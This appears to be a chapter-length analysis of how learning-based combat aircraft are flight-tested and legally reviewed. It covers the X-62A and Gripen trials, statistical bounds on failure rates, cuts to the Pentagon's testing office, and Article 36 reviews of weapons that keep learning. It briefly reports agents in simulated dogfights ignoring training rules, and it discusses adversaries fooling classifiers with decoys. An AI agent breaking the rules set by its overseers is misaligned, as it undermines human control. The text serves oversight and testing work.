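Testers usually start with cheap simulations and move to more realistic and expensive trials. Aerospace America describes this process in Have Remy, a 2025 project in which Lockheed Martin and students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School trained agents to evade missiles. Lockheed produced dozens of agents and ran them through simplified simulations with randomised conditions, hoping that real flight conditions would fall within the simulated range. The best agents went on to more detailed simulations, which students watched from the cockpit. At least five agents then flew a modified F-16 against simulated missiles in about half a dozen flights.

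The agents mostly did what the crews expected. But to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, lifting the crew out of their seats. A pilot on the project said that some manoeuvres did not look like traditional missile evasion. A strange manoeuvre could be a flaw or a good idea that pilots had not thought of, and testers may not be able to tell which from the specification.

The participants concluded that the skills had transferred from simulation to flight. The project supports the training method more than any particular agent, because the participants were not trying to show that the agents dodged every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios.

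After simulation and before flight, engineers run hardware tests, connecting the weapon's own computer and sensors to a simulated mission. These tests can reveal faults such as the rounding differences that changed the result of some of Lockheed's simulated dogfights. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) quotes Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, as saying that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". That understates the value of simulation, which can expose many faults without risking an aircraft, though it can't expose faults that depend on something the simulation's builders left out.

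Operator trials examine the crew and the machine together. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights in small jets at the University of Iowa, where sensors measured pilots' bodily responses for clues about whether they trusted an agent to fly while they managed the wider battle. Trust alone is a poor criterion for passing a system, so a trial of the launcher aircraft, like a test of its display, would also need to include false detections for operators to catch.

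### What a run of successes shows

Suppose the aircraft fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

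After 300 test runs without a failure, testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound. After 3,000 such runs, the bound falls to about 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would then need about 474 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

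The trials also have to be independent. Thirty passes over the same crane on the same afternoon are much weaker evidence than passes over thirty cranes in different places.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. If 290 of the 300 runs took place over desert and ten over a town, the bound for towns is about 26 per cent. An officer who relies on the 1 per cent bound to send the aircraft over a town has misunderstood the report. A million runs are feasible in simulation and would lower the bound to three in a million, but that bound would apply only to the simulated launchers, lorries and weather.

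Retraining makes the system's reliability uncertain again, because the 300 runs without a failure tested the old software. Engineers may have good reason to expect the new version to behave similarly, but those runs do not show that it does. Repeated attempts to pass the test can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A version with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 runs without a failure. If the engineers submit ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. An official who sees only the successful report will overestimate the strength of the evidence, so testers should record every attempt and keep some test cases that the developers never see.

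### The X-62A flights

The best-known flight trials of learned agents used the X-62A, also called VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Test Pilot School operates for research. Agents from four developers first flew it in December 2022 under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which also ran the AlphaDogfight contest. The agents used simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major problems. It said there were "some differences" from the simulation results but did not describe them.

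In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, with the two aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler (2024) reports 21 flights in all and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead says the 21 flights took place before the dogfights.

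Engineers changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight. According to Defense News (2024), they learned to load new software quickly, sometimes while the jet was in the air. This is an excellent way to improve a system, but it means the 21 flights did not all test the same version of the software. Kohler does not say how many of the changes affected learned policies and how many affected hand-written code.

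Two pilots on board could switch off the agent by a means it did not control. They never had to do so during the dogfights, which is encouraging but shows only that no situation looked dangerous enough for them to intervene. The agent could still have broken a training rule without alarming anyone.

The agents in the earlier simulated contest had ignored such rules. For the flights, the team trained and tested them on the aircraft's physical limits, avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and combat training rules. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the tests also covered weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, which concern where an aircraft may shoot and whether anything else is in the way. The Pentagon called these two requirements "ethical". They are closer to rules of engagement than an altitude limit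 is, but they still depend mainly on positions the aircraft can measure.

Pilots' feedback also changed the agents' behaviour. Shield AI (2025), one of the developers, says that pilots found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot and suggested limiting its closing speed according to range. Engineers added this constraint to the training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures. The change is still a clear example of end users' guidance from a flight trial shaping a learned policy.

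The public accounts omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the agents, including how often an agent broke a rule, in simulation or in flight, and which versions the team rejected and why. Officials declined to say who won the dogfights, citing classification. Copp reported in May 2024 that some versions were already beating human pilots, but did not say how many or under what conditions. The programme's manager said the purpose had been to show that such agents could be tested safely, and the flights support this more limited claim.

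After an hour in the X-62A in May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said he had seen enough to trust this still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons, though he also said people would always oversee their use. Statistically, one clean flight is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. Kendall had other information, including briefings on the programme, but a clean flight provides very little evidence of whether an agent would choose the right target.

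### Later flights

In September 2024 a team tested software on the X-62A that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller when the aircraft nears a safety limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports that the software passed all 14 test points while a human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. The tests therefore provide evidence about the safety software but not about a learned agent. If the test points had been independent random trials, the failure rate could still have been as high as 19 per cent. The evidence is stronger than the number of trials suggests, because testers chose difficult points and the design is supported by mathematics.

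In May and June 2025, a Swedish Gripen E fighter flew with Centaur, an agent that the German company Helsing trained by having it fight copies of itself in simulation. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur controlled the aircraft in long-range combat exercises over the Baltic and told the pilot when to fire, while a safety pilot could take back control at any time. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) adds that the weapons were simulated and that the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle and, in some scenarios, cut off command data.

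Cutting off the data was a useful test, because an enemy would try to do the same. But the companies published no count of wins, failures or interventions, and the number of real flights is uncertain. Helsing and TWZ describe all the flights as airborne, whereas Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two took place "via a simulator". Helsing also says that Centaur acquires decades of experience in as little as 24 hours, but all of that experience is simulated, so it cannot replace flights in conditions that the simulator gets wrong.

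ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) reports that the team planned to analyse the data and train the agent further before more flights. Helsing has since announced an uncrewed combat jet based partly on Centaur. Jennings' *Helsing reveals CA-1 Europa autonomous UCAV* reports that the company hopes to field the jet within four years. Flights with a pilot ready to take over are weaker evidence about an aircraft with nobody on board.

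One weakness of the American flights was that the agents did not have to find their opponents with real sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper, criticizes this and the lack of contested environments and uncooperative opponents in the X-62A's flights. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School and Lockheed addressed the sensor problem. An agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

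Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful but does not report how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. Even if 27 independent attempts with the same software had all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent. Finding a jet against the sky is also easier than telling a launcher from a crane on a building site.

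A parallel test that month is more relevant to commanders. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that engineers installed another company's agent and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. The launcher aircraft would need the same kind of rule for its search area. Kohler does not report how often the rules were triggered or whether they ever failed.

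By July 2026 an agent was also flying an ordinary F-16 from the fleet, fitted with a kit that allows the pilot to switch between human and AI control. The programme's manager says that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of modern warfare (DARPA, 2026).

### Who sets the scenarios and the pass marks

Student test pilots did much of the planning in the American trials. They helped to design the dogfight tests, and in Have Remy they defined the missile scenario, shaped the training and gave feedback. The Aviationist (2026) quotes Lockheed's claim that its engineers could develop, debug and test updates within hours. This arrangement gives users real influence over the agent, but some of the same people guided the training and helped to judge the result, so somebody outside the project should design the final test.

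No public account of these flights gives a pass mark. Choosing one means trading off the risk of approving a bad weapon against the risk of rejecting a good one. For example, officials who want the launcher aircraft to fail in no more than 1 per cent of runs might demand 300 runs without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

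An aircraft with a rate of 0.5 per cent, half the maximum officials allow, would fail this test 78 per cent of the time. Its developers would reasonably ask officials to allow a few failures. If officials agree without adding runs, worse aircraft will also pass more easily. More runs reduce both the risk of rejecting good aircraft and the risk of accepting bad ones, but they cost money and delay a weapon that soldiers may be asking for.

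Operators and lawyers are most useful in deciding what counts as a failure. Operators know that launcher crews will flee into a town if an aircraft descends too early. A lawyer might point out that destroying a launcher beside a clinic should not automatically score as a success. Lawyers could also insist on separate pass marks for missed launchers and for strikes on other vehicles, because with one combined score, an aircraft that finds more launchers could pass despite hitting more buses. The Air Force's 2024 account of the X-62A programme describes work by pilots, engineers, laboratories and companies, but does not mention lawyers.

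### What independent testers can refuse

Developers and the officers who ordered a weapon usually want it to pass testing. Congress therefore created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The director, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

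For major programmes, US law requires the director to approve the plan for operational testing before it begins. The director can therefore refuse a plan that tests the launcher aircraft only over empty desert. After the tests, the director reports on whether they were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable, and the department must wait for this report before starting full-rate production. But the director cannot veto the weapon, so senior officials may still buy it after a damning report, although Congress will know that they did so.

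In the Department of Defense memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. He said that the office performed redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Sources give different figures for the office's size before the cut. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 authorised civilian posts, while a defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Vacant posts may explain the difference.

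GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff have an interest in saying that their office is too small, and they described a risk rather than an actual case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. But fewer people with less relevant expertise will probably miss more shortfalls.

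Learning-based weapons could be worse affected than most, because they need specialist testers and another review after each significant retraining. Many may also be developed through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases. Staff told GAO that the armed services might use this route to avoid some testing requirements. Only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the office's list in February 2026, according to a letter from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

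The letter, dated 12 August 2026, says that the list had shrunk from 265 programmes before the reorganisation, and that Congress had since required the department to fund the office adequately. Its signatories, who are critics of the cuts, also complained that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Whatever the merits of the staffing cuts, the loss of the reports matters because they were among the few public sources on how American weapons perform in tests.

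### Opponents who look for untested conditions

Trabucco counts testing among the ways commanders exercise control. Test results from conditions like those of the mission help a commander foresee the weapon's effects. But she concedes in Just Security that no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against adaptable adversaries.

The 3/n bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure assumes that conditions in use resemble those in the test, but an enemy will choose conditions that suit it. Suppose an aircraft always mistakes a lorry for a launcher when a certain kind of pipe is strapped to its roof, and one lorry in 5,000 carries such a pipe. Testers who show the aircraft 3,000 lorries have about a 55 per cent chance of never including one with the pipe. In that case they will report a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent, which is correct for the conditions they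 tested. If the enemy discovers the flaw and straps pipes to every lorry on the road, the aircraft will attack all of them.

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that pilots also fall for decoys, and that every weapon faces countermeasures. The enemy also has to discover the flaw first, perhaps by watching many strikes. But a learned weapon is more exposed in one respect, because every aircraft in the fleet carries the same classifier and will make the same mistake, whereas some pilots will notice what others miss.

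Air forces can narrow the gap by paying a separate team to try to fool the weapon before the enemy does. The team would try pipes, nets, paint and jamming, and would succeed if the aircraft did something unacceptable. Its work produces a list of dangerous conditions instead of a failure rate. The list may be more useful to an officer planning a flight, since it gives reasons not to fly over certain places or against an enemy known to use certain tricks.

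Officials should also ask who would be harmed if the weapon met a condition that nobody had tested. If the enemy finds a net that hides launchers, the air force loses targets. If the enemy finds a way to make lorries look like launchers, the aircraft will attack the lorries and kill their drivers, and a cynical enemy might want the resulting outrage. An air force can reasonably accept much more uncertainty about how the weapon responds to the net than about how it responds to the lorries.

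Tests give a commander good grounds for predicting a weapon's effects when the software is unchanged, conditions match those of the tests and the enemy has not yet adapted. The commander can check the software and conditions before take-off, but to find out whether the enemy has adapted, someone has to keep tracking what the aircraft hit.

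## Legal advice and legal review: records, interviews and surveys

Tests can show how often the launcher aircraft mistakes lorries for launchers. Lawyers then have to decide whether an air force could lawfully use an aircraft with that error rate, and under what conditions. Governments keep most legal reviews of weapons secret, and no full review of a learning-based weapon appears to be public. The evidence therefore comes from legal scholarship, governments' descriptions of their own procedures, expert meetings and a few interviews. The review below of the launcher aircraft is invented.

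### The steps of a review

International law prescribes no format for a legal review, as the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) points out. In outline, a review might go like this:

1. A project office tells the reviewers that the armed forces want to develop, buy or modify a weapon.
2. The office sends a file that describes the weapon, its intended targets and the circumstances in which troops would use it.
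3. The reviewers ask whether any treaty that binds the state bans this kind of weapon, as treaties do for blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. They also ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops could aim it at a military target and limit its effects.
4. They compare the developers' claims with test results, consult engineers, doctors or operators, and ask for more tests if they need them.
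5. They approve the weapon, refuse it, or approve it with conditions.

The legal review of a new rifle bullet may depend mostly on medical evidence about wounds. For the launcher aircraft, the munition is probably easy to review, and most of the work concerns the software that determines where to send it.

### The launcher aircraft under review

The lawyer could begin with the written instructions that the annotators followed. These show what the air force has in effect trained the aircraft to attack, including whether decoys and empty launchers count as targets. The lawyer should also ask which protected vehicles have no label of their own. Suppose the annotators labelled military ambulances as lorries. In a test with 1,000 vehicles labelled as lorries, the classifier mistakes ten for launchers, an error rate of 1 per cent. But if 20 of the 1,000 were ambulances, and six of the ten mistakes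 were ambulances, the error rate for ambulances is 30 per cent. The law gives medical vehicles special protection, and a painted red cross may not show up in an infrared picture, so the lawyer has good reason to ask for a separate label and error rate for ambulances.

For the reward function, the lawyer needs to know how probable it must be that a target is a launcher before firing raises the expected reward, and which other terms change that threshold. The lawyer would also do well to ask how the values in the function have changed over time. If the engineers cut the penalty for a wrong strike to get the aircraft through early training, somebody should confirm that they restored it.

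A lawyer reading the test report should first find out whether the testers flew the same software that the air force wants to field. The lawyer also needs to know where they flew it and how many earlier versions failed. An engineer from outside the project should help interpret the answers, because a lawyer may not notice that a test over desert reveals little about how the software performs over towns.

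Legal advice and review depend on an accurate description of how the air force will use the aircraft. UNODA lists a field manual from UNIDIR with scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, along with legal questions about each. A reviewer could go through scenarios like these with pilots and ask what the aircraft would do. A pilot might mention, for instance, that launchers usually travel in convoy with civilian fuel tankers, a fact the project office had left out of the file.

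If the reviewers conclude that the air force could lawfully use the aircraft over desert, but have almost no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, they can approve it with conditions. Engineers, manual writers and instructors then have to put those conditions into practice.

| Condition | Software | Manual | Operator training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights only over desert | The aircraft rejects search areas outside an approved map | Reasons for excluding towns and woodland | Practice in refusing a request to search a town |
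| No strike below a probability of 0.95 | Crews can raise the threshold but not lower it | Measured error rates at 0.95, including those for ambulances | Why 0.95 on the display may not mean 95 per cent |
| At least 90 per cent of detections likely to be launchers | The planning program asks for a traffic estimate and works out the share | Who supplies the estimate and how recent it must be | Exercises in which the estimate turns out to be wrong |
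| Only reviewed software | The aircraft won't start with any other version | List of approved versions | Checking the version before take-off |

The software can enforce the first condition by itself, but the third depends on an honest estimate of civilian traffic, and an officer who wants the flight to go ahead could enter a low figure. The reviewers could ask the air force to store each estimate and compare it later with the number of vehicles the aircraft detected.

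A condition is useful only if somebody can tell whether the crew has met it. "Do not carry out disproportionate attacks" repeats the law and contains nothing engineers can implement. "No strikes within 300 metres of a building" is cruder, but an engineer can program it and an investigator can check it.

Even when a legal review sets good conditions on a weapon's use, some legal questions arise only on the day of an attack. If reviewers have approved the weapon for desert missions and a column of refugees crosses the desert that morning, the commander's legal adviser has to deal with it. The Lieber Institute reports that participants at a 2023 expert meeting in Sydney saw the boundary between legal review and operational legal advice as one of the main difficulties with autonomous weapons, since the weapon or its surroundings may change during deployment. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal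 Reviews of Military AI*, call reviews essential but insufficient.

### Targeting rules and statistical evidence

Reviewers have usually left most targeting rules for the weapon's users to apply. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, so reviewers do not assess it on that task. The launcher aircraft, however, performs part of the task. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, therefore argue that when armed forces use AI in targeting, the review has to cover targeting law as well as weapons law.

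Colonel Damian Copeland, who chaired a later meeting of the same kind in Sydney, favours a "functional approach", which roughly means listing the tasks the weapon takes over from people and asking which legal rules apply to each. The launcher aircraft's route planning would need little legal attention, its classifier would raise questions about distinction, and its decision to fire without a second check would raise questions about precautions. Copeland and Lauren Sanders, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, have written that reviewers of such functions must consider how much people contribute to targeting decisions, what standard the machine must meet, and how the state will ensure that the machine keeps meeting it.

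The standard is the hardest of these. An international tribunal has judged attackers by whether they had a "reasonable belief" about the target, and at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". A classifier does not hold beliefs, and neither phrase corresponds to a number.

Some lawyers propose that the machine should do at least as well as a trained operator. A reviewer could test this by showing pilots and the classifier the same 1,000 pictures of lorries. If the pilots would have mistakenly attacked 15 and the classifier 10, the classifier passes. But this comparison treats all mistakes alike. If six of the classifier's mistakes were ambulances and the pilots had recognised every ambulance, many lawyers would hesitate to call the classifier better. Pilots may also do worse with still pictures than in the air, where they would circle and look again.

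Under another proposal, the required reliability depends on what happens when the function fails. The aircraft would be allowed to miss quite a few launchers, but to mistake very few lorries, and almost no ambulances, for launchers. This seems the better approach because it makes the reviewers consider who would suffer from each kind of error, though they still have to choose the acceptable error rates.

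Hua describes a more general test proposed by the legal scholar Alan Schuller. If it is reasonably predictable that a learning weapon will comply with humanitarian law, Schuller would require no further human control during its deployment. Hua considers this too lenient, which fits the argument that developers must optimise a weapon for compliance wherever they can. On that view, reviewers would also need to ask what other rewards the engineers had tried.

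Under any of these standards, two careful reviewers could read the same test report and disagree. One might accept an upper bound of 1 per cent on the rate of wrong strikes over desert, while the other asks for 0.1 per cent and ten times as many test runs. Because the law does not settle which is right, a senior official should approve the figure openly, and the reviewers should record their reasons.

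Reviewers may also struggle to get all the relevant technical, military and medical facts about a weapon, which the usual procedure assumes they can obtain. A deep network's results are hard to explain, and a supplier may refuse to disclose what its engineers do know. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* therefore expects that states may have to vary their usual approach for AI.

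Some software may never undergo legal review. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) note in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty obligation covers new "weapons, means or methods of warfare" without defining the terms, and that not every military use of AI will qualify. The launcher aircraft clearly does. But if headquarters installs the same classifier in a program that only marks vehicles on a map for human planners, the lawyers might never see it, even though its errors could lead to the same strikes.

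### Lawyers at the requirement stage

A single review shortly before fielding lets the lawyers examine the finished weapon, but they find problems when these are hardest to fix. Suppose the reviewers notice only then that the data set has no label for ambulances, a problem a lawyer might have solved in an afternoon by reading the labelling instructions three years earlier. The engineers would have to collect more pictures, relabel the old ones and retrain the classifier, and the testers would have to start again. If this takes eight months and commanders are waiting for the aircraft, the reviewers will come under pressure to accept a warning in the manual instead.

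Goussac and Boulanin similarly argue that legal review should happen as early as possible in design and development, because armed forces often settle during procurement whether people will be able to use a system responsibly, and safeguards may be difficult to add later. Commercial habits may make early review harder. In AFCEA's *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability*, André Oboler, who teaches law in Australia, says that private companies tend to consider the relevant laws only after developing a product, though this is one academic's opinion and not a survey finding.

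An early adviser can influence the project in several ways:

- When commanders ask for an aircraft that finds 90 per cent of launchers, the adviser can ask for a limit on wrong strikes in the same document, so that the engineers cannot meet one target by sacrificing the other.
- The adviser can answer annotators' questions while they work, and turn the answers into written rules.
- Before training starts, the adviser can dispute the ratio between the reward for a launcher and the penalty for a wrong strike.
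- The adviser can ask interface designers for records that would let an investigator reconstruct a strike.
- Before the air force signs a contract, the adviser can list the documents that reviewers will need from the supplier.

Advice given this early comes before anyone knows what the trained policy will do. Even a well-meant request, such as a much heavier penalty for wrong strikes, can have odd results, so the adviser needs to come back after training and look at what the aircraft does.

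The obvious objection is that a lawyer who helped design a weapon is a poor judge of it. Suppose the lawyer told the annotators to label decoys as launchers, reasoning that striking a decoy harms nobody. Testers later find that the enemy builds its decoys on civilian lorries and that drivers sleep in the lorries. To refuse approval, the lawyer would have to admit a mistake that set the project back two years. After working with the engineers for so long, the lawyer may also want them to succeed.

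The best arrangement is to divide the work between two lawyers. One advises the project and puts the advice in writing. The other, who does not report to the project's managers, carries out the formal review and can reject the advice. The second lawyer should see the file at several stages, because even an independent reviewer will find problems late if they see it only at the end. The Lieber Institute identifies independence as one of six themes in what states and others said about legal reviews at the UN talks between 2013 and 2023.

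This arrangement is harder for a small country, which may have only two or three lawyers who understand weapons. It could ask a lawyer from another ministry to decide the points the adviser had already given an opinion on, such as the decoys, and let the adviser prepare the rest of the review. That is less independent than a separate review, but probably better than keeping lawyers away from the design to preserve their impartiality, because a reviewer who finds the missing ambulance label too late may be unable to do much about it.

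### Contracts and faster purchasing

Many states will buy learning-based weapons instead of developing them, and their lawyers can review only what the supplier discloses. Goussac and Boulanin therefore see the contract as an opportunity to support legal review. It can require the supplier to provide the documents needed for a thorough review, and it can provide for repeated assessments as the system changes. For the launcher aircraft, the supplier would have to hand over the labelling instructions, the reward function and the results of failed tests, and give notice before each update. Without such terms, the supplier could withhold its labels as a trade secret after the air force has paid.

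The report also says that states cannot simply accept a supplier's assurances, and need either their own experts or trusted outside evaluators to test the claims. Its evidence comes from public documents, a closed workshop and interviews with selected officials and other specialists, but it does not give the number of people interviewed. It explains well how procurement could support legal review but offers weaker evidence of how often this happens.

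Governments are meanwhile trying to buy faster. Goussac and Boulanin describe three cases:

- Britain's 2024 procurement model allows at most three years for digital programmes and five for equipment. The Ministry of Defence wants to field a basic version quickly and then improve it.
- The American Replicator initiative of August 2023 set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon said that its existing rules on autonomous weapons would apply.
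- Ukraine lets military units buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. Reportedly, a product must pass a legal and ethical review before the state funds or lists it, but few details of that review are public.

Releasing a basic version and improving it later suits software development, but the first version, which reviewers assess, could hardly resemble the one troops use a year later. In the American case, Goussac and Boulanin find no explanation in public documents of how the department reconciles speed with thorough legal, safety and ethical review. Ukraine at least has a lawyer review a product before it is listed for units to buy. However, reviewing the product would not stop a unit from flying a drone over a village when it was listed for attacks on armoured vehicles in open country.

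The case for speed is strong, especially for a country under invasion. Goussac and Boulanin note that an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures. If a review takes six months, troops may receive a lawful weapon that no longer works. Early advice could also help, because reviewers who already know the labels and the reward have less to learn at the end.

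### When a changed weapon needs another review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons. States known to conduct reviews generally also review existing weapons whose behaviour someone has modified in a way that could matter legally, and the ICRC agrees with this approach. Weapons that learn in service are harder to fit into it, because their behaviour changes without anyone deciding to modify it.

Before the aircraft first takes off, reviewers probably cannot assess everything it might learn, except in the most tightly limited systems. They would have to foresee what it will encounter, how each encounter will change its software, and whether every resulting behaviour would be lawful. Many writers therefore propose further reviews throughout the weapon's service. But a legal review is supposed to come before use, and if lawyers examine new behaviour only every few months, the aircraft may already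 have used it in combat.

Periodic reviews can solve this problem if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could plausibly learn before the next. Suppose the aircraft may lower its own strike threshold by up to 0.01 a week, starting from 0.95, and the lawyers return every ten weeks. They must be satisfied with a threshold of 0.85, because the aircraft could reach that level before the next review. If they would accept nothing below 0.90, they must return every five weeks or have the engineers stop the threshold at 0.90.

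A threshold is easy to limit in this way, but no similar setting controls how the system distinguishes a launcher from a crane. The closest equivalent is regression testing, with a rule that blocks any new version that mistakes a crane or an ambulance for a launcher when the previous version did not. This protects only the kinds of vehicle that the tests include.

Whether a change needs a new legal review depends on how it affects legal risk, and the number of altered parameters is a poor guide to that. Suppose the aircraft learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving launcher. This serves the same goal more efficiently, and if civilians face no greater risk, a new review would add little. But if the aircraft learns to fire closer to civilians than the original reviewers assumed, it needs a new review, even if the change makes it better at destroying launchers.

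An improvement on average can still create a new risk. Imagine an area with 2,000 lorries and 100 cranes.

| | Lorries mistaken for launchers | Cranes mistaken for launchers | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1% (20) | 1% (1) | 21 |
| After retraining | 0.5% (10) | 5% (5) | 15 |

The new version makes fewer mistakes, but people on building sites are now in five times as much danger. The reviewers might well approve it, perhaps on condition that it is kept away from building sites, but they must be told about the cranes to set that condition.

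William Boothby, who writes on the law of weapons, would accept learning that makes a weapon better at recognising civilians, but not learning that lets it loosen limits derived from targeting law. Testing would have to settle the cases in between. The retrained classifier is one such case, because the same update made it better at recognising lorries and worse at recognising cranes.

Drawing on these arguments, an air force could require a new review in any of the following cases:

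- The weapon will have a new mission, a new kind of target or a new environment.
- The change increases the expected harm to civilians or moves it to different people.
- The weapon can now use force where a limit previously stopped it.
- Its error rate for any protected or civilian class has risen by more than a set amount since the last review.

Whether an update triggers a legal review can depend on which earlier version engineers compare it with. Suppose the air force requires a review whenever an update's error rate for cranes is more than 20 per cent higher than the earlier version's. If engineers compare each update with the one before, ten updates that each raise the rate by 10 per cent will never trigger a review, even though together they multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If engineers compare each update with the last version the lawyers approved, the second will trigger a review,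 because the rate will have risen by 21 per cent (1.1² = 1.21).

Frequent updates also increase the workload of legal reviewers. If engineers release a new version every two weeks, a team that needs four weeks for a full review can review at most half of them. The air force could hire more reviewers or release fewer versions. It could also let automated tests clear minor updates and send only the exceptions to lawyers, but then the lawyers should approve the rules for what counts as minor. Otherwise the engineers will decide a legal question whenever they choose a cut-off for the tests.

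Online learning makes legal review much harder. If 40 aircraft each learn from their own flights, the air force soon has 40 different weapons to review, some of them at remote airfields during a war. Some researchers suggest that weapons could monitor their own learning and report changes that require a review. This could work for changes that the software can measure, such as a lower threshold or a new flight pattern. But an aircraft that has learned to classify cranes as launchers will report only that it has found more launchers. The air force could avoid most of these difficulties by combining the data from all the aircraft, retraining one classifier on the ground and reviewing it before release, although the weapons would then adapt more slowly.

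Cyber weapons also change after approval, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) considers what the timing of their legal reviews suggests for AI that keeps learning. The comparison could help in deciding when to repeat a review, but a state is likely to keep its practice with cyber weapons at least as secret as its practice with aircraft.

### What is known about national practice

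Only a handful of the states bound by Article 36 are known to carry out reviews. Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe the practice as "far from universal". Some other states may carry out reviews without disclosing them, but it is unlikely that most do.

Much of the public information comes from three expert meetings that Australia organised. The 2023 meeting in Sydney drew on ten years of submissions to the UN talks to list 30 elements of possible good practice. The Lieber Institute notes that states' positions on legal reviews had barely developed in that time. Wolf and colleagues report on the 2024 meeting, where experts from eight countries compared their procedures: Australia, Britain, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon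 Systems* (Copeland and Liivoja, 2025) summarises the third meeting, held in Geneva in March 2025, where officials again presented national practice.

These meetings are useful because reviewers seldom discuss their work in public. But the eight countries in Sydney are not a typical sample, because they were willing to send experts to a meeting on legal reviews. A government that never conducts reviews has little reason to attend. Outsiders also cannot compare the procedures that officials describe at such meetings with actual decisions. Lawyers still debate basic questions too. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review*, examines who must conduct a review, when it must take place and which legal standards apply.

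A few governments have published rules. Australia described its review process in 2018, and both Australia and Israel have explained theirs at the UN talks. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, sets requirements for all defence projects that include AI. According to Goussac and Boulanin, each part of the ministry has since appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. They also find no explanation in Britain's new procurement model of how the country's commitments on responsible AI apply to purchases. Japan issued a guideline in June 2025 for research and development on defence systems that use AI, so it applies well before procurement. Lawfulness is one of its principles, but the American principles of 2020 and the British principles of 2022 do not list it separately.

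An appointed officer and a list of principles are a start, but an engineer cannot work out from them how many ambulances the classifier may misidentify. Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish more specific expectations, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, the documents that suppliers must provide and the tests they must run. Companies could then design for those requirements from the beginning.

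Governments have legitimate reasons to keep individual reviews secret. If the enemy learned that the aircraft hunting its launchers is allowed to fly only over desert, it would park them in towns. But a government could publish how many weapons it reviewed in a year, how many it approved with conditions, how many it refused and whether anyone overruled the reviewers. This information would reveal very little about any one weapon but would show whether reviews ever change anything.

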